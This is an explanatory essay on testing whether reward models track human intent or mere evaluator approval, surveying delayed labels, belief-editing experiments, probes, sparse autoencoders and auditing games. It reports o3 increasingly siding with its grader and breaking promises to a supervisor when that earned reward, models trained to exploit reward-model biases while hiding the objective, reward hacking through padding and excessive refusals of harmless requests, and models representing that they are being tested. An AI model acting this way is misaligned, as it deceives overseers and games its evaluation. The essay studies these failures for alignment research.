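Later events can provide labels for some outputs that no evaluator can judge. Developers could record a reward model's scores for research plans or forecasts, wait for the results, and compare the scores with them. The results must come after the model's training data was collected, because otherwise the data might include them.

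The most useful cases are those where reviewers turned out to be wrong. Suppose developers collect 20 pairs of plans in which reviewers preferred one plan but the other worked better. An intent-tracking model with enough knowledge might favor the better plan in 70 percent of such pairs, and an approval-tracking model in 30 percent. If the reward model favors the better plan in 12 of the 20 pairs, the odds of intent-tracking are multiplied by

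(0.7 / 0.3)^12 × (0.3 / 0.7)^8 ≈ 30

Someone who started with odds of 5 to 3 would move to about 49 to 1. A few surprising outcomes can therefore shift the odds more than thousands of ordinary test cases, because both accounts predict the same scores on the ordinary ones.

But this evidence comes from plans that finish quickly and that someone chose to carry out. Fluri and colleagues point out that if a suspect stays in jail, nobody can verify a prediction that the suspect would have committed another crime if released. Similarly, if developers use a reward model to decide which plans to fund, they will never learn whether the rejected plans would have worked. They could fund some plans at random to correct for this, but a ten-year plan would still take ten years. By then, its result might be weak evidence about the reward models in use.

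### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can make a model believe that a grader and the developers disagree, instead of looking for cases where they happen to disagree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which found a growing tendency in OpenAI's o3 to side with the grader.

They started with harmless choices of programming style. A list comprehension, for example, is a compact alternative to a for-loop in Python, and neither is inherently better. The experiment had four steps:

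1. Write descriptions of imaginary worlds in which the grader prefers one style or the other. Write matching descriptions for users, for OpenAI's leadership and for a fictional European law.
2. Have a language model turn each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on those preferences.
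3. Train two copies of the same model. One reads that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, while the other reads the reverse.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning these preferences, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The result is a gap:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users want loops) − (rate when the grader wants loops and users want comprehensions)

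A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. The researchers needed opposing preferences because models that learned only one party's preference tended to attribute it to the others too. Such a model might write comprehensions to please users, even though the documents mentioned only the grader.

To test the method, they trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a known party. On short programming tasks, the gaps always correctly identified that party. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader instead. They also tested a version that had learned to cheat on programming tests when Redwood Research trained it. Its average grader gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

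The main experiment used four versions of o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader gap grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. But on some sets the increase was small or uncertain.

The researchers then replaced programming style with a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish.

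| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. In a test where the late version believed that honesty earned the reward, it would have looked far more honest than the early version.

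This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affected o3's behavior, but it comes from one training run. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and training method extensively before the measurement worked reliably. If a new model showed no gap, beliefs about the grader might not affect its behavior, or it might not have learned or recalled the documents. More capable models might also recognize that someone had planted the beliefs.

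### The same test for a reward model

The models in this experiment were policies, which choose what to write or do. A reward model only scores what others have written, so an analogous test would look for changes in its scores. Suppose developers invent a programming function called fastparse and train two copies of a reward model on different documents:

| Copy | What the documents say about fastparse | What they say reviewers believe |
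|---|---|---|
| A | It has a serious security flaw | It is safe |
| B | It is safe | It has a serious security flaw |

Both copies then score pairs of programs that are identical except that one uses fastparse. Let D be each copy's score for the program with fastparse minus its score for the one without. If the scores track intent, D should be lower in copy A, where the function is dangerous. If they track approval, D should be lower in copy B, where reviewers would object. If D were 0.4 in copy A and −0.6 in copy B, the scores would be following the reviewers' beliefs.

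Developers could run this test on uncheckable outputs too, because they wouldn't need to know how good the programs are overall. But the test goes beyond behavioral evidence because it changes the model's weights. Researchers can also edit a model's activations directly.

A reward model may be harder to test this way than a policy. In some of the transcripts, o3 recalled the documents in its written reasoning before acting on them, but a standard reward model outputs only a score. Training a reward model on documents could also disrupt the link between its internal state and its score. Developers would need to try the method on reward models deliberately trained to track either quality or approval before trusting it on others.

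Even a clear result would apply most directly to flaws that developers can describe. A reward model's scores might reflect a fact stated outright in documents but not a subtle flaw that the model detects only from patterns in code. Developers also can't write documents about a flaw that no one has discovered.

### A rival that passes all four

Suppose developers use all these methods and can now check a larger set of outputs, C₂. A reward model that predicts what the best-informed evaluators would approve of after hearing a debate gives the right scores throughout C₂, including on planted flaws and settled predictions. Its scores are consistent if those evaluators are consistent. In the fastparse test, its scores follow the facts rather than the ordinary reviewers' judgments, because the best-informed evaluators would know the facts. Its scores are wrong only on outputs that would fool even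 those evaluators, and nobody has labels for those outputs. The original argument therefore applies again, with C₂ in place of C.

The tests would still have changed the odds. In the earlier example, approval-tracking had a probability of 0.3 and intent-tracking had 0.5. Checkable tests left the probability of intent-tracking at 0.625. Suppose that 0.2 of the 0.3 was for tracking ordinary reviewers and 0.1 was for tracking the best-informed evaluators. If the new tests rule out tracking ordinary reviewers, the probability of intent-tracking rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. More tests of the same kinds would leave the odds at 5 to 1 in favor of intent-tracking, unless they enlarged C₂ to include outputs that now fool the best-informed evaluators.

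## What can be learned by looking inside a reward model?

No graded test can distinguish a reward model that tracks intent from one that tracks the approval of the best-informed evaluators, but the two calculate their scores differently. Anyone who has a reward model's weights can record the intermediate values it computes, alter some of them, and see how the score changes. This evidence might show which kind of model it is.

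### What the evidence has to show

It wouldn't be enough to find that a reward model represents quality somewhere, because in a failure of reporting the score ignores that representation. Two conditions together would show that the score depends on quality:

1. When an output's quality improves and its expected approval stays the same, the score rises.
2. When expected approval improves and quality stays the same, the score doesn't change.

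The condition about approval is an instance of causal invariance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses this term for the requirement that a reward not respond to properties, such as length, that don't affect true quality. Like consistency, invariance doesn't require the score to respond to quality at all.

To certify that a reward model captures human intent, researchers would have to show that both conditions also hold on outputs no one can check. They could try this without knowing the correct scores, as in the fastparse test. If they found the part of the internal state that represents quality, they could change it while the model scores a ten-year research plan and see whether the score changes.

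### How a score splits into parts

Most reward models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the network keeps a list of numbers called an activation. Each layer has two components that add to this list. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at one position. After the last layer, the model computes the score from the activation at the end of the text:

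r = w · h + b

Here h is the final activation, w is a fixed list of weights, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Since h is the sum of everything the components added, the score is a sum as well:

r = w · (starting activation) + w · (what each component added, summed over components) + b

Real models also rescale the activation just before this step, so the split is exact only if every part gets the same scaling factor.

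Suppose a tiny reward model has two layers, an activation of two numbers, and a readout with weights w = (2, 0) and bias b = 0.5. It scores a program that contains a security flaw. Layer 1 detects the flaw and records it in the second number, which has zero weight in the readout. Layer 2 then uses the second number to lower the first.

| Part | What it adds | Contribution to the score | Score if the readout came here | Change in final score after patching |
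|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting activation | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 1.5 | – |
| Layer 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | +2.0 |
| Layer 2 | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 |

The contributions and the constant add up to the final score of −0.5. Calculating the contributions is called attribution. Applying the readout to an unfinished activation, as in the fourth column, is called projection. Projection shows at what depth a preference appears.

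In an activation patching experiment, researchers copy one component's output from another run into this one, run the remaining layers, and record how the score changes. The last column uses outputs from a run on the same program without the flaw, where neither layer adds anything and the score is 1.5. Replacing layer 1's output removes the record of the flaw, so layer 2 doesn't apply the penalty and the score rises by 2.0. Attribution gave layer 1 a contribution of zero, although the whole penalty depends on its output.

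### Contributions that don't predict effects

The same gap appears in real reward models. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) adapted these techniques to reward models and applied them to two open ones, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs for each. In Skywork, the score difference between the preferred and rejected replies reached half its final size only about 90 percent of the way through the layers. In both models, the MLP in the last layer was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. These results might suggest that the last few layers compute the preference.

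Nadaf then patched all 64 components, two in each of 32 layers, and compared their effects with their contributions. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 means the rankings match completely, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one reverses the other. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects, and in Skywork they tended to have somewhat smaller ones.

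These averages come from only three preference pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. Patching every component takes about half an hour per pair, while attribution takes ten seconds. The six correlations range from −0.445 to 0.125, so the exact averages mean little, but none is close to the strong positive value that would justify using attribution instead of patching.

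On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest contribution, 5.60, but almost no effect when patched. The first layer's MLP had the largest patching effect, 30.31. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, arguing that other paths can compensate for a change late in the network, but later layers can't recover what an early layer failed to supply. Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because nothing comes after the last MLP that could compensate for a change there. The last MLP may add about the same amount to both replies' scores, which would leave the gap between them unchanged.

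Patching the first layer had an effect of 30.31, but the average gap between preferred and rejected replies on helpfulness was only 6.4. The patch may therefore have produced an activation unlike any the model normally computes. The library includes a check for such cases. A large patching effect shows that the model needs a component, but the model may need it only to process the text.

Nadaf's results show why it is unsafe to infer what a reward model's score depends on from its largest contributors. Even if those contributors respond to sound reasoning, they could add the same amount to good and bad replies. A representation of quality in an earlier layer could also control the score while contributing nothing directly.

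Nadaf also tested concept directions. A concept direction is the average difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of texts, such as replies that agree with the user and replies that don't. Adding the agreement direction to an activation should make the model process a reply as if it agreed more with the user. In Skywork, adding one unit of the agreement direction raised the score by 1.00, while adding one unit of the helpfulness direction raised it by 0.85.

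This may be only weak evidence that the score favors agreement over helpfulness. For all six concepts tested, the effect was about 2.9 times the cosine between the concept direction and w, as one would expect if the added direction passed almost unchanged to the readout. The experiment would then mostly repeat what the cosine already showed. In a separate test with two pairs of replies, Skywork gave the sycophantic replies lower scores, so its "agreement" direction may represent something other than sycophancy.

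### Probing for the truth behind a wrong answer

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of a text from a model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, as the readout does. Researchers often score a probe that predicts truth by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every false statement above every true one gives 0.

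*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested whether probes can find the right answer when a model gives a wrong one. The researchers trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. These models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. For example, when Bob's name appeared with an addition problem, they learned to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high.

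The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's, where the best probes had an AUROC of 0.79. A probe that had learned Bob's mistakes would get 0.53, and one trained with the right answers would get 0.87, so the best probes recovered about three quarters of the gap. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiment on Mamba, a network with a different design, and its probes also exceeded 0.7 in the harder test.

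These results give some support to the idea that a model can retain the correct answer while outputting a different one. But the probes were trained on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's own answer are the same, so a probe could have learned to track either. When the name changed to Bob, probes in the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's wrong answer. A reward model computes its score from the last layer, so a signal for quality in the middle layers may not affect the score.

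In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) shows that a probe trained on only one kind of prompt can mislead a researcher. A language model was given a secret value, 0 or 1, in its prompt, and training rewarded it for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. A probe trained to read the secret value on ally prompts got an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts. It looked as if the model had learned to keep the true value out of its activations. But a probe trained on both kinds of prompt got 1.000 on the same activations.

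On ally prompts, the true value always equals the answer the task calls for, so a probe that fits the labels may have learned either one. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes classified every held-out ally prompt correctly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival prompts.

The perfect score shows only that the value was still recoverable. The prompt stated the value, so the probe may have recovered a stored copy, which is much easier than finding a judgment the model had computed. The successful probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labeled rival prompts.

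A probe trained to detect quality in a reward model might detect approval instead, because the two coincide on the checkable outputs used to train it. Researchers need training examples in which quality and approval differ. They also need to show that the reward model's score depends on what the probe detects, because a probe can detect information that has no effect on the score.

### Features for known flaws

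Each entry of an activation usually mixes many properties. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Each direction d is called a feature, and f is its strength in this activation. Most features have a strength of zero. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most. In the final layer, feature 1 contributes f₁ × (w · d₁) to the score, so researchers can break down a score by feature instead of by component.

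Sun, Yu and colleagues (*SteerRM*, 2026) used this technique to make six reward models less sensitive to formatting. They generated 500 pairs of identically worded replies, one with headings and bold text and the other plain. They picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference, then set them to zero while the models scored other replies. They tested the models on RM-Bench, where the more heavily formatted reply is sometimes the wrong one and sometimes the right one.

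| Which reply has the better formatting | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The wrong one | +7.3 points |
| Neither | −1.0 points |
| The right one | −5.1 points |

One would expect this pattern if the features carried formatting and the models had been using it as a shortcut. The evidence is causal because the researchers changed the features and measured the scores. A simpler method, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, reduced overall accuracy to between 48 and 60 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In Skywork, the subtraction seems to have reversed the bias, since accuracy rose to 81.5 percent when the wrong reply had the better formatting and fell to 20.8 percent when the right one did.

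*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to cases where a reward model's preference flips for no good reason. GPT-4o paraphrased the words that most affected the score in pairs of replies until the reward model scored the wrong reply higher. A classifier then labeled pairs as altered or original. For a newer Skywork model, on a dataset about harmlessness, the classifier's accuracy was 94.6 percent with the autoencoder's features and 50.9 percent with raw activations. Part of that success might come from recognizing GPT-4o's style, because GPT-4o produced every altered pair.

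Repairing the preferences was harder than detecting the change. Suppressing the most overactive features restored the correct preference in 29.5 percent of the paraphrased pairs, but made the preference wrong in 14.2 percent of the original pairs. A learned correction fixed 81.3 percent of the errors caused by stock phrases, such as a warning added to the better reply, but only 20.5 percent of those caused by paraphrasing. This may be because a stock phrase activates a few distinctive features, while a paraphrase changes many features slightly.

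In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for features behind reward hacking, in which a language model earns higher scores without giving better answers. They trained a new reward model to account for the difference between a language model's answers before and after RLHF, then flagged features that added unusually large amounts to the score on known examples of hacking. They found 22 features connected with long answers, including padding and restatement, and 19 connected with excessive caution. The flagged features' total contribution distinguished hacked answers from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. When the researchers retrained the language model with a penalty on those features, its refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 23.4 percent to 8.2 percent.

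These features belong to a reconstruction, whose scores correlated with those of the original reward models at 0.81 to 0.89 by rank. The method also needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of hacking to flag anything. Similarly, Sun and colleagues had to know that formatting was a problem, and the study of instability began with changes people could recognize as irrelevant. This work therefore shows that researchers can locate a flaw inside a reward model once they can demonstrate it, but not that they can find one no evaluator has noticed.

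### Teams searching for a hidden objective

A more open-ended test is to give investigators a model without telling them what is wrong with it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes such a test at Anthropic. The model was a chatbot, not a reward model, but it was trained to exploit flaws in reward models. The researchers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these biases and for not disclosing them. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

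Four teams then investigated the model.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data, sparse autoencoders allowed | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data, sparse autoencoders allowed | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | More than 70 | No |

The fastest solution came from one researcher who gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One feature responded to text about reward-model biases and led the researcher to the invented documents. But another team with the same tools needed 31 hours, and the team without sparse autoencoders needed only 10. All three successful teams found the documents in the training data, so access to the data may have mattered more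 than access to the activations.

Marks and colleagues later found that a search by meaning could replace the winning step. Given the same sentence as a query, a small separate model ranked one of the invented documents 20th in the collection. This search never examined the audited model, so it couldn't have revealed hidden knowledge. Sparse autoencoders succeeded in some cases where the search failed. For example, features for reward-model biases became active while the model was merely writing a recipe with unnecessary chocolate. The researchers concluded that internal tools can help in principle, but that they would need more blind tests to know whether the tools help in practice.

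*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. After being trained to resist questioning, the rebuilt model almost never revealed its objective, even under methods that had worked on the original. A sparse autoencoder made for the unmodified Llama still had a feature that became active when the rebuilt model exploited several of the biases and when it read the invented documents. But in the unmodified model, the same feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry. The researchers didn't run another contest, so they couldn't say whether an investigator would have recognized the feature's importance.

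A larger comparison is less favorable to internal tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviors and had an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each one. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified 35.5 percent of the behaviors. The best additional tool, which made the model continue many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that examined or changed activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. These tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. The agent sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence, so a stronger investigator might do better.

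This comparison may understate the value of internal tools for reward models. The tools that did best in *AuditBench* all work by getting a model to write something revealing. A standard reward model writes no text, so investigators can study only its scores, training data and internal workings.

### An experiment to separate quality from approval

The most direct test would find separate directions for quality and approval inside a reward model, vary each, and measure the score. Sun and colleagues did something similar for formatting. For code, the experiment could go like this:

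1. Collect equal numbers of four kinds of program: sound programs that reviewers approve, sound ones they reject, vulnerable ones they approve, and vulnerable ones they reject. The vulnerable programs that reviewers approve can contain planted flaws.
2. Train one probe to predict whether a program is sound and another to predict whether reviewers approve of it. In this collection, neither property predicts the other. Test both probes on kinds of flaw that were absent from their training.
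3. While the reward model scores a new program, move an activation in a middle layer along the quality direction, then let the later layers run and record the score. Do the same for approval. Keep the changes within the range that ordinary programs produce, and compare them with random changes of the same size.
4. Repeat the measurements on programs that no one can check.

The changes should come well before the last layer, because adding a direction v to the final activation changes the score by w · v whatever the earlier layers do. Doing so wouldn't show how the model uses the information.

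The two directions will probably overlap, which can make the results misleading. Suppose that a step along the quality direction raises the model's internal estimate of quality by 1 but also raises its estimate of approval by 0.5. A step along the approval direction raises approval by 1 and quality by 0.5. The quality step increases the score by 0.5, and the approval step increases it by 1.0. It looks as if both matter, but if Q and A are the score's true sensitivities to quality and approval, then

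Q + 0.5A = 0.5

0.5Q + A = 1.0

The solution is Q = 0 and A = 1, so the score depends only on approval. The quality step raised the score only because it also raised approval. Researchers therefore have to measure how much each step changes both estimates, or construct steps that change only one.

With the overlap removed, the possible results would mean different things:

| Effect of quality | Effect of approval | Most likely explanation |
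|---|---|---|
| Large | Near zero | The score tracks quality. |
| Near zero | Large | The score tracks approval, even though the model represents quality. |
| Large | Large | The score mixes the two. |
| No reliable quality direction found | Large | The model can't judge quality, or the probe missed the signal. |

As with the contrastive belief experiments, researchers should first try the method on models whose training target they know. They would also need some reason to think that the quality direction still represents quality on programs no one can check.

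A bad result would be easier to interpret than a good one. If the score rose with approval while quality stayed fixed, even on programs with planted flaws, developers would know that the reward model fails to capture intent without assuming anything about uncheckable outputs.

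## Does internal evidence escape the same argument?

A good result would show that the score rises along a direction that researchers have labeled "quality". They would have chosen that label because the direction separated programs known to be sound from programs known to be vulnerable. Nobody has a set of ten-year research plans already known to be good or bad, so the claim that the direction still represents quality for such plans is another extrapolation from cases that people could check.

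### Two readings of one probe

Suppose researchers train a probe to detect "this is correct" from a reward model's activations, using programs, proofs and factual claims whose labels someone can vouch for. For all of these examples, "this is correct" and "the best-informed people think this is correct" are either both true or both false, so a probe for either one fits the labels. Testing the probe on held-out examples can't show which one it detects, because the two match on those examples too.

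| Text | Correct? | Would the best-informed people think so? | Can it be in the labeled collection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program with a planted flaw that ordinary reviewers miss | No | No | Yes |
| Proof with an error that no living mathematician would find | No | Yes | No |

Planted flaws can rule out the possibility that the probe detects ordinary reviewers' opinions, since whoever planted the flaw knows about it. Only the faulty proof would distinguish between the other two possibilities, and nobody would know how to label it. If the probe detects opinion, researchers could push the activations along its direction, see the score rise, and wrongly conclude that the score tracks quality.

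Researchers could compare the probe with a second tool, such as a sparse autoencoder that has a feature labeled "sound arguments". But someone chose that label by looking at texts that people understood, so the second tool needs the same kind of validation as the first. Goodman's problem with "green" and "grue" therefore applies to the names of a model's parts as well as to its scores.

### Searching for knowledge without labels

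Researchers could avoid the problem if they could find what a model knows without using labels at all. One early method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that probabilities should be consistent. If a statement has an 80 percent chance of being true, its negation has a 20 percent chance. The method shows a language model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trains a probe p on the activations to minimize

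loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The hope was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would satisfy this rule.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of sorting the questions into two groups satisfies the consistency loss of contrast-consistent search equally well. Take a probe that outputs 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no" when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Its loss is zero on every question, though it has nothing to do with truth. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe. Which probe training finds depends on inductive bias, so the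 method needs the same kind of assumption it was meant to avoid.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what the method finds in practice. They asked a language model whether movie reviews were positive and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods that use no labels had classified the original reviews well, but with the extra words their accuracy fell to 50 percent, which is chance. The simpler methods mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many runs of contrast-consistent search.

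In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review itself. Another prompt did not state her opinion of the text, but showed that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's likely answer. They differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The simpler methods usually classified these texts correctly.

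These experiments used models from 2022 and earlier, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the review experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. Their broader argument doesn't depend on that experiment. A language model predicts text better if it represents what various people and groups believe, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Adding more consistency rules would rule out probes that detect the word "banana", but could still allow probes that detect what some person or group believes.

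A probe trained with correct labels worked well throughout these experiments, but no such labels exist for a reward model's judgments of outputs the evaluator cannot check.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer

Even with labels, a feature can separate good from bad examples for the wrong reason. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried to find features of good reasoning. They used solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They treated a thousand solutions with rewards of at least 2 as good reasoning and a thousand with rewards of at most 0.5 as bad, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations that these texts produced in Llama-3.1-8B.

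Some of its 16,384 features separated the two groups very cleanly. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none, the selected features scored 0.79, while all the features together scored 0.005. But the groups also differed in ways that had little to do with reasoning:

| Property | High reward | Low reward |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 1,211 words | 453 words |
| Puts a final answer in a box | 99% | 69% |
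| Closes the reasoning section properly | 100% | 83% |

A classifier that used only these three properties separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.70, though this varied a lot between subsets of the data. Another, which counted words and short phrases without using any activations, reached 0.84. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether the solution was complete. The results are stronger evidence that surface wording is enough to tell the groups apart. The word-counting classifier still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and answer markers from the text, so the groups must also have differed in something other than the boxed answers.

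An autoencoder that wasn't trained on these solutions didn't separate them at all, which suggests that the 0.79 came from fitting this particular collection. The researchers ran each experiment once and didn't test how changing features affected the model's behavior.

They caught the confound because anyone can count words and look for a box. If a feature tracked the opinions of the best-informed evaluators, there would be no such property to check, and the feature would pass every control those evaluators could design.

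### Beliefs that no one can observe

A detector of deception is hard to grade for a similar reason. To label an example as deceptive, researchers need to know both what the model said and what it believed at the time. They can instruct a model to lie, but the model is then following instructions, and a detector that recognizes such lies may miss a lie that nobody asked for. Farquhar and colleagues note that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. Labeling a failure of reporting in a reward model raises the same difficulty, because researchers must know that the model represents a flaw that its score ignores.

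Anthropic ran into this problem with a tool that turns activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewarded accurate reconstruction, so it needed no labels for what the activation meant. The descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented its situation as a test when its output didn't mention one.

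No one can check directly whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect such a belief. When they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, the descriptions mentioned testing less often. They also compared tests with ordinary use, where the tool flagged only 2 of 50 programming sessions, both about designing tests. This is reasonable evidence, but a representation of "this text resembles a test" would respond to these changes in much the same way as a belief about being tested.

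The descriptions also contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more accurate than specific claims, and that claims repeated over several words of the input were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the input, which anyone can read, but they rely on the same rules of thumb for claims about what the model is thinking.

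### A simulator that no one could recognize

The Alignment Research Center described a case in which looking inside a model would be little help. Some entrants in its contest had proposed detecting the human simulator from its internal workings. They reasoned that because it has to model human reasoning, it should be easy to convert into a system that predicts other human behavior. Developers could then penalize any reporter that is easy to convert in this way.

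The counterexample is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. It gives the same answers as the plain simulator, but its workings are so scrambled that nobody can easily convert it to another task. The Center's extreme example is indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique many researchers consider plausible. It would hide which of several equivalent programs of the same size a scrambled program came from. The Center argues that developers could do little with such a simulator except run it, and that simpler scrambling would defeat the actual proposals. If simulating a human is much simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge, the scrambled simulator could still be simpler than a direct translator. Passing the test therefore wouldn't show which of the two developers had.

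Another proposal was to intervene on the predictor by changing its state until the reporter gave a different answer, then rerun the later steps and check that the reporter's remaining answers made sense. The Center also has a worst-case counterexample to this test, a reporter that checks one part of the predictor for signs of tampering. If it finds none, it simulates a human. If it finds some, it treats the change as a coded instruction and describes what a human would expect to see in the altered situation. Its answers would all be plausible without depending on the predictor's information about the situation.

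Both counterexamples concern reporters that developers have trained to pass the test. Ordinary reward model training doesn't reward a model for hiding how it works, so a reward model that scrambles its approval-tracking is much less likely than one that tracks approval without scrambling it. Developers can avoid rewarding concealment by using probes and interventions only to examine a finished model, because training against a probe would reward the model for defeating it.

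### Eight checks and eighteen quintillion sums

The weights of a reward model are a finite list of numbers that determines every score it will ever give. R and R′, the two models that no graded test could tell apart, must therefore have different weights. A defender of internal evidence can argue that the weights contain, in principle, everything needed to distinguish the two models.

Developers can already get a reward model's score for any research plan by running the model. Studying the weights can show how the model computes that score, but the weights don't contain the plan's outcome. Studying them therefore helps only if the way the model computes a score is evidence that the score is correct.

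Internal evidence is sometimes very good. A simple circuit for adding two 32-bit numbers consists of 32 copies of one unit. Each unit takes one digit from each number, plus a carry, and outputs a digit of the sum and a new carry. These three inputs are each 0 or 1, so a unit has only eight possible input combinations. An engineer who checks those eight cases and the wiring has shown that the circuit is right for all 2^64 (about 18 quintillion) pairs of numbers, though almost none of them have been tested. A circuit for Kripke's "quus" would need an extra part to detect numbers of 57 or more, and the engineer could see that this circuit has no such part.

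R′ would likewise need a part that detects the evaluator's horizon and reverses the score. If researchers understood a reward model well enough to rule out such a part, they could dismiss R′ without labels from beyond the horizon. They couldn't dismiss approval-tracking this way, because it uses the same mechanism on both sides of the horizon. Finding the same mechanism everywhere supports extrapolation only if researchers also know what that mechanism computes.

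Researchers could justify trusting some mechanisms without relying on a record of correct labels. Imagine a reward model that finds the length of a list in a program, compares it with the positions the program may read, and lowers the score if the program can read past the end. Such a program is faulty because of what a list is, whether or not any reviewer would notice, so trusting this mechanism avoids the regress for that one flaw. Researchers have no such argument for a direction inside the model that happens to distinguish successful research plans from failures. They would have to know why it works, which would take a theory of what makes research succeed.

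Interventions are also useful because they show what the model does with a direction that a probe can only show to vary with quality. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number but told in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the text description of its activations and added the corresponding change to the activations themselves. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect. So the representation described as "reward" was influencing the answer, whether or not that is the right name for it.

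### Proofs about inputs that nobody has tried

Formal verification makes the engineer's reasoning about the adding circuit rigorous for software, including neural networks. Suppose a small network takes two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes

h = the larger of 0 and a − b

score = 0.5 + 2h

Since a − b is at most 1, h lies between 0 and 1, so the score lies between 0.5 and 2.5. This holds for infinitely many inputs, and proving it doesn't require running the network on any of them.

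Verification quickly gets harder as a network grows. A unit like h is either at zero or above it, and for each combination of these states, the network is a linear formula. A verifier can check every combination, but 100 units allow up to 2^100 of them, more than a million trillion trillion. Agarwal's trilemma reflects this difficulty, although existing tools can prove properties of small networks over limited ranges of inputs.

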